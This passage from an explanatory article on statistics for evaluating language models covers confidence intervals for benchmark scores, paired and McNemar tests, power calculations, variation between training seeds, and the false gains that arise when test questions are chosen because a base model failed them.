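Bowyer and colleagues looked for the same kind of failure in benchmarks without groups. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95%.

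They recommend two alternatives for a single run. The Wilson interval uses the same normal approximation but works out which true accuracies are compatible with the observed one. With observed accuracy p, n questions and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[p + z²/(2n) ± (z/(2n))√(4np(1 − p) + z²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, an assumption about which accuracies are plausible before the test. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, then after s correct answers out of n the accuracy follows the distribution

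Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s)

and the 95% interval runs from its 2.5% point to its 97.5% point. Standard statistical software calculates both intervals in a line or two.

| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 of 100 correct | 44.2–63.8% | 44.3–63.4% | 44.2–63.5% |
| 9 of 30 correct | 13.6–46.4% | 16.7–47.9% | 16.7–48.0% |
| 30 of 30 correct | 100–100% | 88.6–100% | 88.8–99.9% |

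The methods differ by less than half a point for the invented claim's 54%, but by about three points at the interval's lower end for nine correct AIME problems. The usual interval fails completely for a perfect score, where its width is zero. Bowyer and colleagues found such zero-width intervals in real results on the fifteen problems of the second 2025 AIME paper.

Their 92.5% is an average over all accuracies, including those near 0 and 1, where the approximation is worst. A model with a true accuracy of 98% has a 13% chance of answering all 100 out of 100 questions correctly, in which case the usual interval wrongly excludes 98%. The approximation works much better near 50%. This partly reconciles the critics with Wang, who considers the theorem adequate above about 100 questions. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a cut-off because the number needed depends on the case. They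 argue that the better intervals are just as easy to calculate and no worse on large benchmarks, which is convincing when each question has one answer marked right or wrong.

The simulations favour the Bayesian method because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that its prior assumes, which guarantees the right coverage on average. With other distributions, its coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the normal approximation. The Wilson interval did well without a prior.

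Neither simple alternative applies directly to an average of ten runs, because each question then has a fractional score. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a more complex Bayesian model for repeated attempts, and say they don't know how best to build a non-Bayesian version. Miller's method handles repeated runs easily by averaging the runs on each question, then calculating the standard error from those n averages. A reader who has only the overall average can put it into the Wilson formula with n = 30, but the interval will be somewhat too wide because it ignores the benefit of averaging.

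### Comparing two models question by question

A claimed gain is a difference between two scores, and both models usually answer the same questions. An unlucky draw of hard questions lowers both scores, so much of the data noise cancels. Miller's paired standard error takes this into account by working with the difference on each question. In terms of variances,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

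where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if the two models tend to succeed on the same questions.

Wang calculated how much pairing and averaging help on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, for models near 50% accuracy. Without pairing, a difference has to reach about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and combining it with averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also found, across more than 100,000 pairs of models, that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. When a paper publishes only percentages, readers can therefore do a rough test by dividing the gain by the standard error of one score. A rise from 54% to 61% on 100 questions is about 1.4 standard errors.

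Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in these paired comparisons, whereas data noise was the larger of the two for the single AIME score. The results are compatible because pairing reduces data noise, by cancelling the question difficulty that both models share, but doesn't remove the randomness in each model's answers. Averaging several runs therefore helps a comparison more than it helps a single score.

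How much a gain on AIME proves depends on how strongly the two models' solve rates correlate across problems. DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points was 3.2 standard errors when the thirty problems were treated as fixed. For AIME problems in general, it would be about 2.1 standard errors if the correlation were 0.9, but only 1.2 if it were 0.5. DeepScaleR's lead of 8.0 points on the following year's problems is better evidence than either calculation.

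With one run of each model, an exact McNemar test avoids the normal approximation. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a report on a Yiddish language model, describes the procedure. The test uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models are equally good, each of these questions is equally likely to favour either model. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

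Suppose the invented method gained 15 questions and lost 8. Accuracy rises by seven points, and the 77 questions whose results didn't change drop out of the test. The chance of 15 or more heads in 23 tosses of a fair coin is 0.105, and counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles it to 0.21, so a method with no effect would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. The paired standard error is 4.7 points, which gives an approximate p-value of 0.14 and a 95% interval from −2 to +16 points, so neither approach rules out chance as the explanation for the gain.

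The same percentages could hide very different evidence:

| Questions gained | Questions lost | Net gain | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 0.039 |
| 9 | 2 | 7 | 0.065 |
| 15 | 8 | 7 | 0.21 |
| 25 | 18 | 7 | 0.36 |

If a team publishes its results for each question, readers can find out which row applies. The test can't detect whether the team picked the best of several seeds or chose questions that the old model had failed, because it assumes the published results are the only ones.

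### How many questions a gain needs

A p-value of 0.21 doesn't show that the method is useless. If the method really does gain seven points and the models disagree on 23% of questions, a test with 100 questions has less than a one-in-three chance of reaching significance. Researchers call this chance the power of the test and usually aim for 80%. With d as the share of questions on which the models disagree and δ as the true gain, the number of questions needed is approximately

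n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ²

For d = 0.23 and δ = 0.07, this gives about 366 questions.

Low power also exaggerates the gains that reach significance. With 23 disagreements, the exact test requires at least 17 gains against 6 losses, a net gain of 11 points. If the true gain is seven points, every significant gain with that many disagreements overstates it, which is another form of the winner's curse. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle permissions, addresses this problem by reporting the smallest difference that its test can reliably detect with only 45 scenarios and flagging significant results that fall below it.

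Under the exact test, a net gain must be at least six questions to be significant at the 5% level, since five gains and no losses give p = 0.063. Six questions is 13 points on 45 scenarios and 20 points on one run of a thirty-problem AIME.

A simpler version of the formula gives the smallest gain that a test of fixed size can detect with 80% power. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, uses 3.42√(d/n) at the 1% significance level, where d is the share of items on which systems disagree and n is the number of items. At the less strict 5% level, the factor is 2.80. Its top five trained systems disagree on 3.6% of its 322 items, so the smallest detectable gap at the 1% level is 3.6 points, but the largest gap between them is 2.8 points. Each language has about 26 items, so even a large gap within one language could be noise, and *PolyRoute* does not rank the systems by language.

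Miller's version works with variances and shows what extra runs would buy:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²(A)/K(A) + σ²(B)/K(B)) / δ²

Here ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' solve rates, and the other two terms are each model's prediction variance divided by its number of runs. In Miller's main example, detecting a gain of 3 points takes 969 questions, so Miller advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000.

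That example contains a mistake. If two models' solve rates each have a variance of 1/12 and their correlation is 0.5, ω² is 1/12, not the paper's 1/9, and the required number of questions is 727. The example also assumes no prediction noise. With one run per model and the prediction variance of 1/6 that Miller uses elsewhere, the requirement rises to about 3,600. The advice to aim for 1,000 questions is therefore optimistic for single runs, even though the mistake overstated the requirement.

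### GPQA Diamond and the noise that fits the claim

The full GPQA set has 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer by searching the web. Skilled non-experts got 34% right after spending more than half an hour on average, and experts got 65%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the Diamond subset keeps the 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This filter relied on people's answers, so it didn't single out questions that a particular model happened to miss. It does distort comparisons with people, because the expert validators scored 100% on Diamond by construction, while the experts' 65% accuracy is for the full set.

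With 198 questions, a score of 77% has a standard error of 3.0 points. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss scored from 74% to 80% across settings. Every setting used the same questions, so the data noise should largely cancel, and the spread should be compared with the prediction noise rather than the full 3.0 points. In Wang's model of how solve rates vary between questions, prediction noise is half of the total variance, which gives a standard error of about 2.1 points for one run here. Eight single runs of an unchanged model would then typically span 6 points. If each of Epoch's averages covered many runs, a 6-point difference would be too large for chance. Noise is still the likelier explanation, because Epoch saw the same spread with an unchanged set-up.

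Which noise the standard error includes matters more in Epoch AI's check of developers' own scores. Epoch runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, but its standard errors are still between 2.0 and 3.2 points because they include data noise. It measured GPT-5 at 84.5% with a standard error of 2.2 points; a single run would have had a standard error of about 2.6 points. Epoch used these standard errors to compare its scores for eight models with published ones, seven of which came from the developers, and found no significant difference for any model.

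But when a developer and Epoch test the same model on the same questions, their scores share the data noise, so this test is too lenient. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, scored 69.8% according to its developer, Meta, and 67.0% according to Epoch, which counted the gap as one standard error. Under Wang's model, the gap would be about 1.2 standard errors if Meta ran the test once, but more than 3 if Meta averaged 16 runs, as Epoch did. Even a gap that large could come from a different prompt. Epoch suspects that such differences in set-up caused a much larger gap for an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 65% according to Anthropic and 55% according to Epoch.

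Data noise does belong in the error bar when GPQA Diamond is used to claim that one model is better than another at difficult science questions in general. By Miller's formula, the smallest gain the benchmark can detect with 80% power is 12.9 points if each model runs once and 6.8 points if each runs ten times. These figures correct the same error in the paper, which gives 13.2 and 7.5. They also depend on the correlation of 0.5. Two versions of one model would probably agree more closely, which would make a smaller gain detectable.

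Scores have since risen so high that such gaps are impossible between the top models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated". The three highest scores on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* are 96.3%, 96.1% and 95.3%, so first and third differ by two questions. At 190 correct answers out of 198, the usual 95% interval runs from 93.2% to 98.7% and the Wilson interval from 92.2% to 97.9%. The choice of formula therefore moves the ends of the interval by about as much as the gap between first and third.

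A model at 96.3% misses about seven questions, so two wrong entries in the answer key could matter as much as that gap. Standard errors can't reveal such mistakes, since every run uses the same answer key. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found mislabelled answers by looking for questions on which stronger models agree less with the official answer. They treated GPQA's labels as correct when scoring their method, because checking those labels takes specialist knowledge.

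## Repeating the training: a study of Greek-language reasoning

An error bar for one finished model doesn't include the variation between models trained with different seeds. Evidence that a training method works also has to account for that variation.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, but accuracy wasn't improving. For several weeks they blamed the training data and built five more versions of it. Then they retrained one model, changing only the seed. The score moved by up to 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or recipe they had measured.

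### One recipe, three models

The study covers Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, OpenAI's Gpt-OSS-20B and two of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. All four are mixture-of-experts models, which divide much of the network into blocks called experts and send each piece of text through only a few of them. They have 21 to 36 billion parameters but use about 4 billion at a time.

The seed experiment used only the Qwen model, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained three times on about 60,000 Greek examples of worked reasoning. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The seed set the starting values of some added parameters and the order of the examples. Their full benchmark has 5,156 questions (1,345 in mathematics, 3,267 in commonsense and 544 in logic), but the seed results appear to come from a 1,000-question version. The overall score is the average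 of the three subject scores.

| Training seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

All three models answered the same questions with greedy decoding, so the differences in their scores did not come from question selection or random sampling of words. They came from training, provided the greedy answers were repeatable. In *Phantom Gains*, 7.5% of an unchanged model's greedy answers switched between right and wrong on a second run. But when Kirouane and Petrocheilos regenerated all 5,156 answers from one of their Qwen models, every answer was identical.

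Equally capable models can score differently if they happen to miss different questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the usual margin for 1,000 questions at ±3.4 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.7 points. The three scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. If chance misses were the only cause, three runs would spread that widely less than once in 500 experiments, so the models almost certainly differed in how well they handled this kind of test.

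Between seeds 42 and 43, the logic score fell by 20.6 points, which accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points lost overall. Each logic question asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown, and the score averages the accuracy on the three types. In one case, changing the seed cut accuracy on the true statements from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model had shifted towards answering "unknown". That drop alone would lower the overall score by 7.5 points. Training with seed 43 may have changed the model's default answer more than it damaged its reasoning.

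### Selected data, random data and all the data

Before the seed experiment, the team had put much of its effort into choosing better training examples. It scored each example for structure, giving high marks to reasoning that tries an idea, checks it and backtracks, and low marks to text that only justifies an answer. It then trained one model on the 15,607 highest-scoring examples and another on 15,607 drawn at random from the same pool. The team had predicted in advance that the first model would score more than 2 points higher.

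| Training examples | How chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 62,562 | The whole pool | 69.5 |
| 15,607 | Highest structure scores | 69.5 |
| 15,607 | At random | 69.0 |

These results also overturned an earlier conclusion that smaller training sets produced better models. That conclusion came from comparing sets from different versions of the corpus, which differed in content as well as size. When all the examples came from one pool, models trained on a quarter of them scored no better or worse than models trained on all of them.

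Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that data selection does nothing, which is more than three single runs can show. If one run has a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 4.4 × √2, or 6.2. The 95% margin around the half-point difference is then about ±12 points, so selection could help or harm by several points and this experiment wouldn't detect it. That margin also assumes that the seed noise, measured on one configuration, applies here. The comparison removes the evidence for selecting data by structure, but it doesn't show that the method fails.

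One accuracy effect held up because the team could compare many runs. Some of its Qwen models trained only on reasoning examples, while others had a second phase that added ordinary conversation. A single pair differed by 6.3 points, which seed noise could explain. Over the whole project, however, six reasoning-only models averaged 73.6 and nine two-phase models averaged 66.7. Randomly shuffling the labels among the 15 scores produces a gap this large with probability 0.0008. But the models also differed in corpus version, and shuffling labels only within each version leaves 16 arrangements and raises p to 0.125. The second phase probably lowered accuracy, but settling the question would require a comparison balanced across corpus versions.

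### An interval over training runs

More evaluation runs can't reveal training-seed variation, because they all test the same model. The model from seed 43 would score 68.7 however often the team repeated the greedy test. Suppose instead that the models sampled their answers, with a standard deviation of E between evaluation runs and T between trained models. With R trained models and K evaluation runs of each,

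variance of the average score = (T² + E²/K) / R

If T is 4.4 points and E is 1.5, one evaluation of one model has a standard error of 4.6 points. Evaluating that model 64 times reduces the standard error only to 4.4, but training three models and evaluating each once reduces it to 2.7.

To make the training run the unit, a researcher first reduces each trained model to one score, averaging its evaluation runs if there are several. The 95% interval is then

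mean ± t × s/√R

where s is the standard deviation of the R scores. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and replaces the usual 1.96, because a standard deviation estimated from a few runs is itself uncertain. For the Greek study the mean is 73.8, s is 4.4 and t is 4.303, so the interval is 73.8 ± 10.9, or 62.9 to 84.7. The next table shows how the margin would shrink if further runs left s unchanged.

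| Training runs | t | 95% margin | Margin if 1.96 is used by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.303 | ±10.9 points | ±5.0 points |
| 4 | 3.182 | ±7.0 points | ±4.3 points |
| 5 | 2.776 | ±5.5 points | ±3.9 points |
| 10 | 2.262 | ±3.1 points | ±2.7 points |

Going from three runs to five halves the margin, and further runs shrink it more slowly. *CRAX* (2026), a reinforcement-learning benchmark, reports a similar pattern from training with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. The average interval narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five.

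The t-interval assumes that scores follow a roughly normal distribution, and the Greek scores may not. Two runs scored near 76 and one near 69, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos read as an occasional training failure rather than ordinary variation between runs. If they are right, the useful figure is how often training fails, and one failure in three runs is compatible with any rate from about 1% to 91%. Their estimate of the standard deviation is nearly as imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

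Repeating the training also does not remove any bias in the test. Most of the Greek mathematics questions were machine-translated by a model from the same family as the one that wrote much of the training data. The original Qwen model scored 95.6% on questions translated by people and 90.7% on the machine translations. The fine-tuned models scored slightly higher on the machine translations, probably because they had learned that style of Greek, and training with more seeds would not have removed this advantage.

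### Golden seeds

Researchers who used reinforcement learning to control simulated robots ran into this problem years earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different methods. They also noted that published results often averaged only the best few of several runs. According to *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), several well-known code collections included a search for the best seed.

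Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, deliberately searched across random seeds in computer vision. He trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled images, with 10,000 different seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, but ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. The best score is about what chance would produce, since the highest of 10,000 normal draws is on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, or 90.9% here. On the larger ImageNet collection, accuracy varied by about half a point across 50 seeds for each of three pretrained networks. Picard says the field treats gains as large as either of these ranges as significant.

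A team can find such a "golden seed" unintentionally, because researchers who keep adjusting a method and retain whatever scores best will also retain some lucky runs. Picard points out that major vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year and tend to favour the highest scores, so a field can collectively select lucky seeds even if each team tries only one.

The golden seed may not yield a better model. Picard thought some seeds were intrinsically better. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, tested this by training 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and scoring each on two halves of the test set. After full-length training, the networks in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. Their high scores came from suiting the particular images in the first half. In such a case, Bethard's advice to choose the seed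 on validation data is safe but improves accuracy very little.

Jordan found real differences between seeds when training was unstable, as in fine-tuning the language model BERT-Large, or when the test data was of a different kind from the training data. The Greek runs look more like these exceptions. If so, a team that wants one good model to release could sensibly discard the model from seed 43. But the best of three scores overstates what the recipe usually achieves, and a fair comparison would also use the best of three runs for the rival recipe.

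### A gain reported seed by seed

Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitLens*, published the score from every training run, so readers can calculate the interval themselves. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on a tenth of a problem collection, choosing the problems that least activated certain parts of the model. For comparison, they trained it on a random tenth. With five seeds per method, the GSM8K results were:

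| Training seed | Selected problems | Random problems | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 85.97% | 84.61% | +1.36 |
| 3407 | 83.70% | 83.85% | −0.15 |
| 31415 | 89.99% | 84.00% | +5.99 |
| 2024 | 84.91% | 83.02% | +1.89 |
| 7 | 84.46% | 83.62% | +0.84 |

The average gain is 2.0 points and the differences have a standard deviation of 2.4, so the 95% interval runs from −0.9 to +4.9. Much of the gain comes from seed 31415, and without it the average is 1.0. A team that ran only one seed could have reported a gain of 6 points with seed 31415 or no gain with seed 3407.

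Chen and colleagues also compared one pair of models question by question. The selected-data model correctly answered 73 questions that the other model missed, and missed 35 that the other answered correctly, giving a p-value of 0.00033. This test can show that one trained model beats another, but not that the selection method would produce a better model again. Puzzlingly, the counts also imply a score of 87.5% for the selected-data model, which none of its five runs achieved.

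The paper relies on effect sizes to evaluate the method itself, because an exact test on five seeds can't reach the 5% level. The lowest possible p-value is 0.063, the same as for five questions gained and none lost, so the test would need at least six seeds.

### When training is too expensive to repeat

Each of those runs took about 38 hours on eight A100 processors, or 304 processor-hours. At the observed spread, detecting a true gain of 2 points with 80% power would take about eleven pairs of runs, or 6,700 processor-hours. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that, with a standard deviation of 5 points, each method needs 16 runs to detect a 5-point gain, 44 for 3 points and about 99 for 2. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that confirming an effect with 90% power would take 11 runs per recipe for 6.3 points and 40 for 3.2, but they lacked the resources for either. Training a model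 from scratch takes even more computing, and *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) says that comparisons at that scale are uncommonly repeated.

The expense of repeating the training is a good reason to publish a single run, but a single run supports fewer claims. A developer can still claim that its released model beats another model. Evaluation runs and a paired comparison are enough to support that claim, because users receive the released model and not a new one trained with the same recipe. DeepScaleR's gain on AIME is evidence for this kind of claim.

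A claim about the method needs a gain well above the likely seed noise, which won't be 7.7 points in every study. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents trained small language models, most standard deviations over three seeds were between 1 and 3 points, but the largest was 6.9. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) compared three ways of adapting one model to the same task. Across three seeds, scores under one of them ranged from 68.4% to 83.2%, while scores under each of the other two varied by no more than 1.6 points. Repeating only the older method, or the one that takes less compute, can therefore understate the noise. In the *CircuitLens* results, the GSM8K scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 points with random problems and 2.5 with selected ones.

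Some gains are so large that variation between training runs hardly matters. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained agents to do machine-learning work, using three seeds per method. On tasks like those in training, its new method beat the baseline by an average of 20.8 points, while the baseline's scores had a standard deviation of 1.0.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos were similarly selective in their claims when they later trained their Qwen model further with reinforcement learning, using one seed for each version of the reward. They declined to claim the accuracy rise of more than 3 points as a gain, but they did claim that the training taught the model to finish its answers properly. The share of answers without the requested final line fell from 24.1% to between 2.5% and 5.6% under three different rewards, but only to 22.1% under random rewards. That share had ranged from 3% to 41% across seeds in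 the earlier fine-tuning, so one low figure would have been weak evidence. The seed is a much less plausible explanation for three low figures from the same starting model, especially since the share barely changed in the random-reward run.

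## Questions chosen because the base model failed them

Repeating the runs or the training can't correct a gain that comes from the choice of questions. A difficulty filter can create such a gain with a single base model. Suppose a researcher runs the model once, keeps the questions it got wrong, and reports how many of them the new method solves. The base model scores zero on these questions by construction, so every correct answer looks like an improvement. But the base model failed some of them through bad luck and would solve those on another attempt.

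### What an unchanged model scores on its own failures

Let p be a question's solve rate. The base model fails the question with probability 1 − p, in which case the filter keeps it, and solves it on an independent second run with probability p. Averaged over all questions, the chance of failing first and then succeeding is the mean of p(1 − p). The unchanged model's expected score on the kept questions is therefore

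mean of p(1 − p) / mean of (1 − p)

If solve rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the base model has a 1/2 chance of failing a question on the first attempt and a 1/6 chance of failing it first and then solving it on a second attempt. Its expected score when retested on the questions it failed is therefore one third, so a method that does nothing would appear to raise accuracy from 0% to 33%. This is regression to the mean. The filter picks questions for an extreme result, and the next result is less extreme.

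A stricter filter keeps only questions that the model failed k times in a row, which happens with probability (1 − p)^k. With evenly spread solve rates, the expected score on one new attempt is

mean of p(1 − p)^k / mean of (1 − p)^k = [1/((k + 1)(k + 2))] / [1/(k + 1)] = 1/(k + 2)

Some researchers instead give the new model k attempts as well and count a question as solved if any attempt succeeds. Under that rule, an unchanged model solves k/(2k + 1) of the kept questions.

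| Failures required (k) | Questions kept | Unchanged model, one new attempt | Unchanged model, k new attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 25% | 40% |
| 4 | 20% | 17% | 44% |
| 8 | 11% | 10% | 47% |
| 128 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 50% |

More failures make the filter safer if the new model gets one attempt. If it gets k attempts, they make the problem worse.

Real solve rates aren't evenly spread, but a reader can often estimate the effect from the variation between seeds, because the mean of p(1 − p) determines prediction noise. The small DeepSeek base model averaged 28.7% on the thirty AIME'24 problems, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between seeds. The mean of p(1 − p) is then 30 × 0.048², or 0.069. Dividing that by the average failure rate, 0.713, gives 9.7%, so the unchanged model would solve about two of the 21 problems it typically fails if it tried them again.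 This is well below the third that evenly spread solve rates would give, because many AIME problems are far too hard for this model and luck has less effect on them.

The filter also hides losses. On a full benchmark, an unchanged model run a second time loses, on average, as many questions as it gains. In the invented claim, the new method gained 15 questions and lost 8, and the exact test gave p = 0.21. If the team had reported only the 46 questions that the old model failed, readers would have seen 15 gains and no losses, and the same test would have given p = 0.00006. Yet 15 out of 46 is 33%, which is what an unchanged model with evenly spread solve rates would be expected to score on those questions.

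### Problems solved for the first time

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Average accuracy can't distinguish between the two, which is a good reason to look at questions the base model failed.

Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, built a benchmark to do so. They narrowed 53,682 competition-style mathematics problems to 184 candidates and then drew 1,024 answers to each candidate from a range of small open models. For each base model, the test set consists of the problems it failed all 1,024 times. Their measure is the expansion rate:

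expansion rate = problems solved by the trained model in k attempts but not by the base model in k attempts / all problems in the set

Each set contains only problems that the base model failed, so every problem the trained model solves counts as expansion. The 1.5B DeepSeek model failed 115 problems. DeepScaleR, the same model after reinforcement learning, solved six of them (5.2%), and two NVIDIA models trained from the same base solved 7.8% and 9.6%. Skywork-OR1, a 7B model, solved 21.2% of the 99 problems that its own base had failed. Two Qwen3 models that learned from a stronger model's worked solutions reached 58.9% and 66.4%.

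A model may still be able to solve a problem it has failed a thousand times, and the trained model also gets 1,024 attempts. If solve rates were evenly spread, an unchanged model would solve half of the problems on a second run and appear to have gained new abilities. Real sets contain many problems with solve rates at or extremely close to zero, so the true figure is lower, but only another run of the base model can show how much lower. Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise users to evaluate the base model before training and expect it to score almost zero. If that evaluation draws new answers, it serves as a control without training.

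The lack of a control barely weakens their main conclusion, that current reinforcement-learning methods solve few new problems, because luck can only have raised the rates of 5% to 10%. The missing control matters more for Skywork-OR1's 21%, which they treat as a promising sign that training methods with more exploration work better.

Choosing questions that a model failed also tends to select faulty ones. If the answer key is wrong, a model can reason perfectly and still fail 1,024 times, and some marking programs reject correct answers because they read only the first boxed number. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore restricted the set to problems with whole-number answers and kept a problem only if one of two stronger models, o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini, reproduced the official answer within two attempts. The remaining problems aren't especially hard for people. GPT-5 estimated their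 difficulty on a ten-point scale, and the median was 4. Among the 41 problems that every base model failed, the highest rating was 6.5.

### A frozen control for the expansion rate

*Phantom Gains* measured how many previously unsolved problems a model solves when it is tested again without further training. The researchers drew 128 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of the 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME contests, then repeated the evaluation. The model failed all 128 attempts at 25 of the problems in the first evaluation but solved seven of those in the second, an expansion rate of 28%.

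Exactly one of the model's 128 answers to each of the seven questions was correct. One question asks for the probability that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The 15 divisors have 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets, but the model usually left out the empty set and divided by 32,767. It divided by 32,768 once in the second evaluation.

A model that fails a question 128 times may still have a small chance of solving it. At a solve rate of 1%, a model has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts and a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128. With 95% confidence, 128 failures rule out only solve rates above 2.3%.

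The obvious fix is to require two correct answers, which removes all seven false expansions. The researchers could test this without further evaluations because each of their training experiments had begun with its own evaluation of the untrained model. Those eleven evaluations give 110 ordered pairs of a "before" and an "after". Across those pairs, requiring two correct answers still gave an average expansion rate of 5.8%, although the rate should have been zero because the model had not changed.

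The next table compares these frozen-model results with those of two trained models. One answered each problem eight times and was trained on the solutions that agreed with its most common answer (majority vote). The other was trained on correct solutions written by a larger model, gpt-oss-120b (distillation).

| Correct answers required, out of 128 | Frozen, first pair | Frozen, average of 110 pairs | Self-trained | Distilled |
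|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 17.6% | 14.3% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 0% | 5.8% | 4.8% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 0% | 2.3% | 0% | 45.5% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 36.4% |

The self-trained model did no better than the frozen one at any threshold. If the first frozen pair had been the only control, the self-trained model's 4.8% under the two-success rule would have looked like real expansion. The distilled model was far above the frozen average at every threshold.

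A control is also a noisy measurement. The 95% interval around the 5.8% runs from 3.8% to 7.8%. The researchers recalculated the figure from every set of four of the eleven evaluations and got estimates from 2.2% to 9.8%. With nine evaluations, the estimates stayed within two percentage points of the original, but partly because any nine share most of their data with the full set. This result therefore doesn't show that nine evaluations are generally enough.

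The researchers also checked whether a calculation could replace the measurement. The calculation gave 4.4%, which is too low because it used each problem's observed solve rate and so gave problems the model had never solved a zero chance of success. They therefore advise measuring the frozen rate.

### Replacing the threshold with a test

The researchers then replaced the threshold with a four-step method that uses all the evidence about how often the untrained model solves each problem.

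They first pooled the eleven evaluations of the untrained model, which gives 1,408 answers per problem (11 × 128). All the trained models share this baseline, so a model no longer benefits from an unlucky "before" run of its own.

For each problem, they then compared the trained model's number of correct answers out of 128 with the baseline's number out of 1,408, using a one-sided Fisher exact test. The test asks how often the trained model would get at least its observed share of the correct answers if somebody shuffled all 1,536 answers and dealt 128 of them to it. Suppose the untrained model never solved the problem and the trained model solved it once. The single correct answer would land among the trained model's 128 with probability 128/1,536, or 0.083, which is weak evidence. If the trained model solved it twice, the probability would be

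(128 × 127) / (1,536 × 1,535) = 0.0069

which is much harder to put down to luck.

Sixty tests at the 5% level could produce about three false alarms, so the third step controls the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the reported gains. In the usual procedure, the researcher sorts the 60 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/60, the next with 0.05 × 2/60 and so on. The largest p-value that falls below its limit counts as a detection, and so do all the smaller ones.

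Finally, they checked the procedure for false detections. They held out each of the eleven evaluations of the frozen model in turn and ran the whole procedure on it as if it came from a trained model. None produced a detection. Without the third step, there would have been 13 false detections in 660 tests.

### What survived the controls

For the main comparison, the researchers trained every model on roughly the same number of examples from one collection of problems that didn't overlap with the test. They focused on 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Distillation significantly improved accuracy on 8 to 11 of them, depending on the training seed, while three forms of self-training improved accuracy on zero to two.

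These 22 problems were chosen using the baseline answers, so the counts probably slightly understate their true solve rates. The effect must be small, because the frozen control again produced no detections on such problems. A stricter correction for multiple tests lowered the number of detections to 6 or 7 for distillation and left at most 2 for self-training.

Distillation also raised overall accuracy by 13 to 16 points, while majority-vote self-training changed it by between −1.5 and +3.3 points. A regression model suggests that distillation helped more on these rarely solved problems than on others. Beyond its overall effect, it multiplied the odds of solving them by nearly seven relative to STaR, a self-training method that keeps the model's own solutions if their final answers are correct. This comparison may understate the benefit of distillation, because the distilled models ran out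 of space before finishing 36% to 46% of their answers. However, one of the self-trained models had collapsed into endless repetition, so its low count is poor evidence about its method.

The evidence on problems the base model never solved is inconclusive. Only ten of the 22 problems had no correct answer in 1,408 attempts. Across seeds, distillation improved five of those ten and self-training improved two, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). *Phantom Gains* therefore claims an advantage for distillation only on problems the base model can solve, but rarely. Its text also states that no self-trained model solved any of the ten more than once in 128 attempts. This contradicts its table, which lists a detection for two self-training runs, because a detection on one of these problems requires at least two successes.

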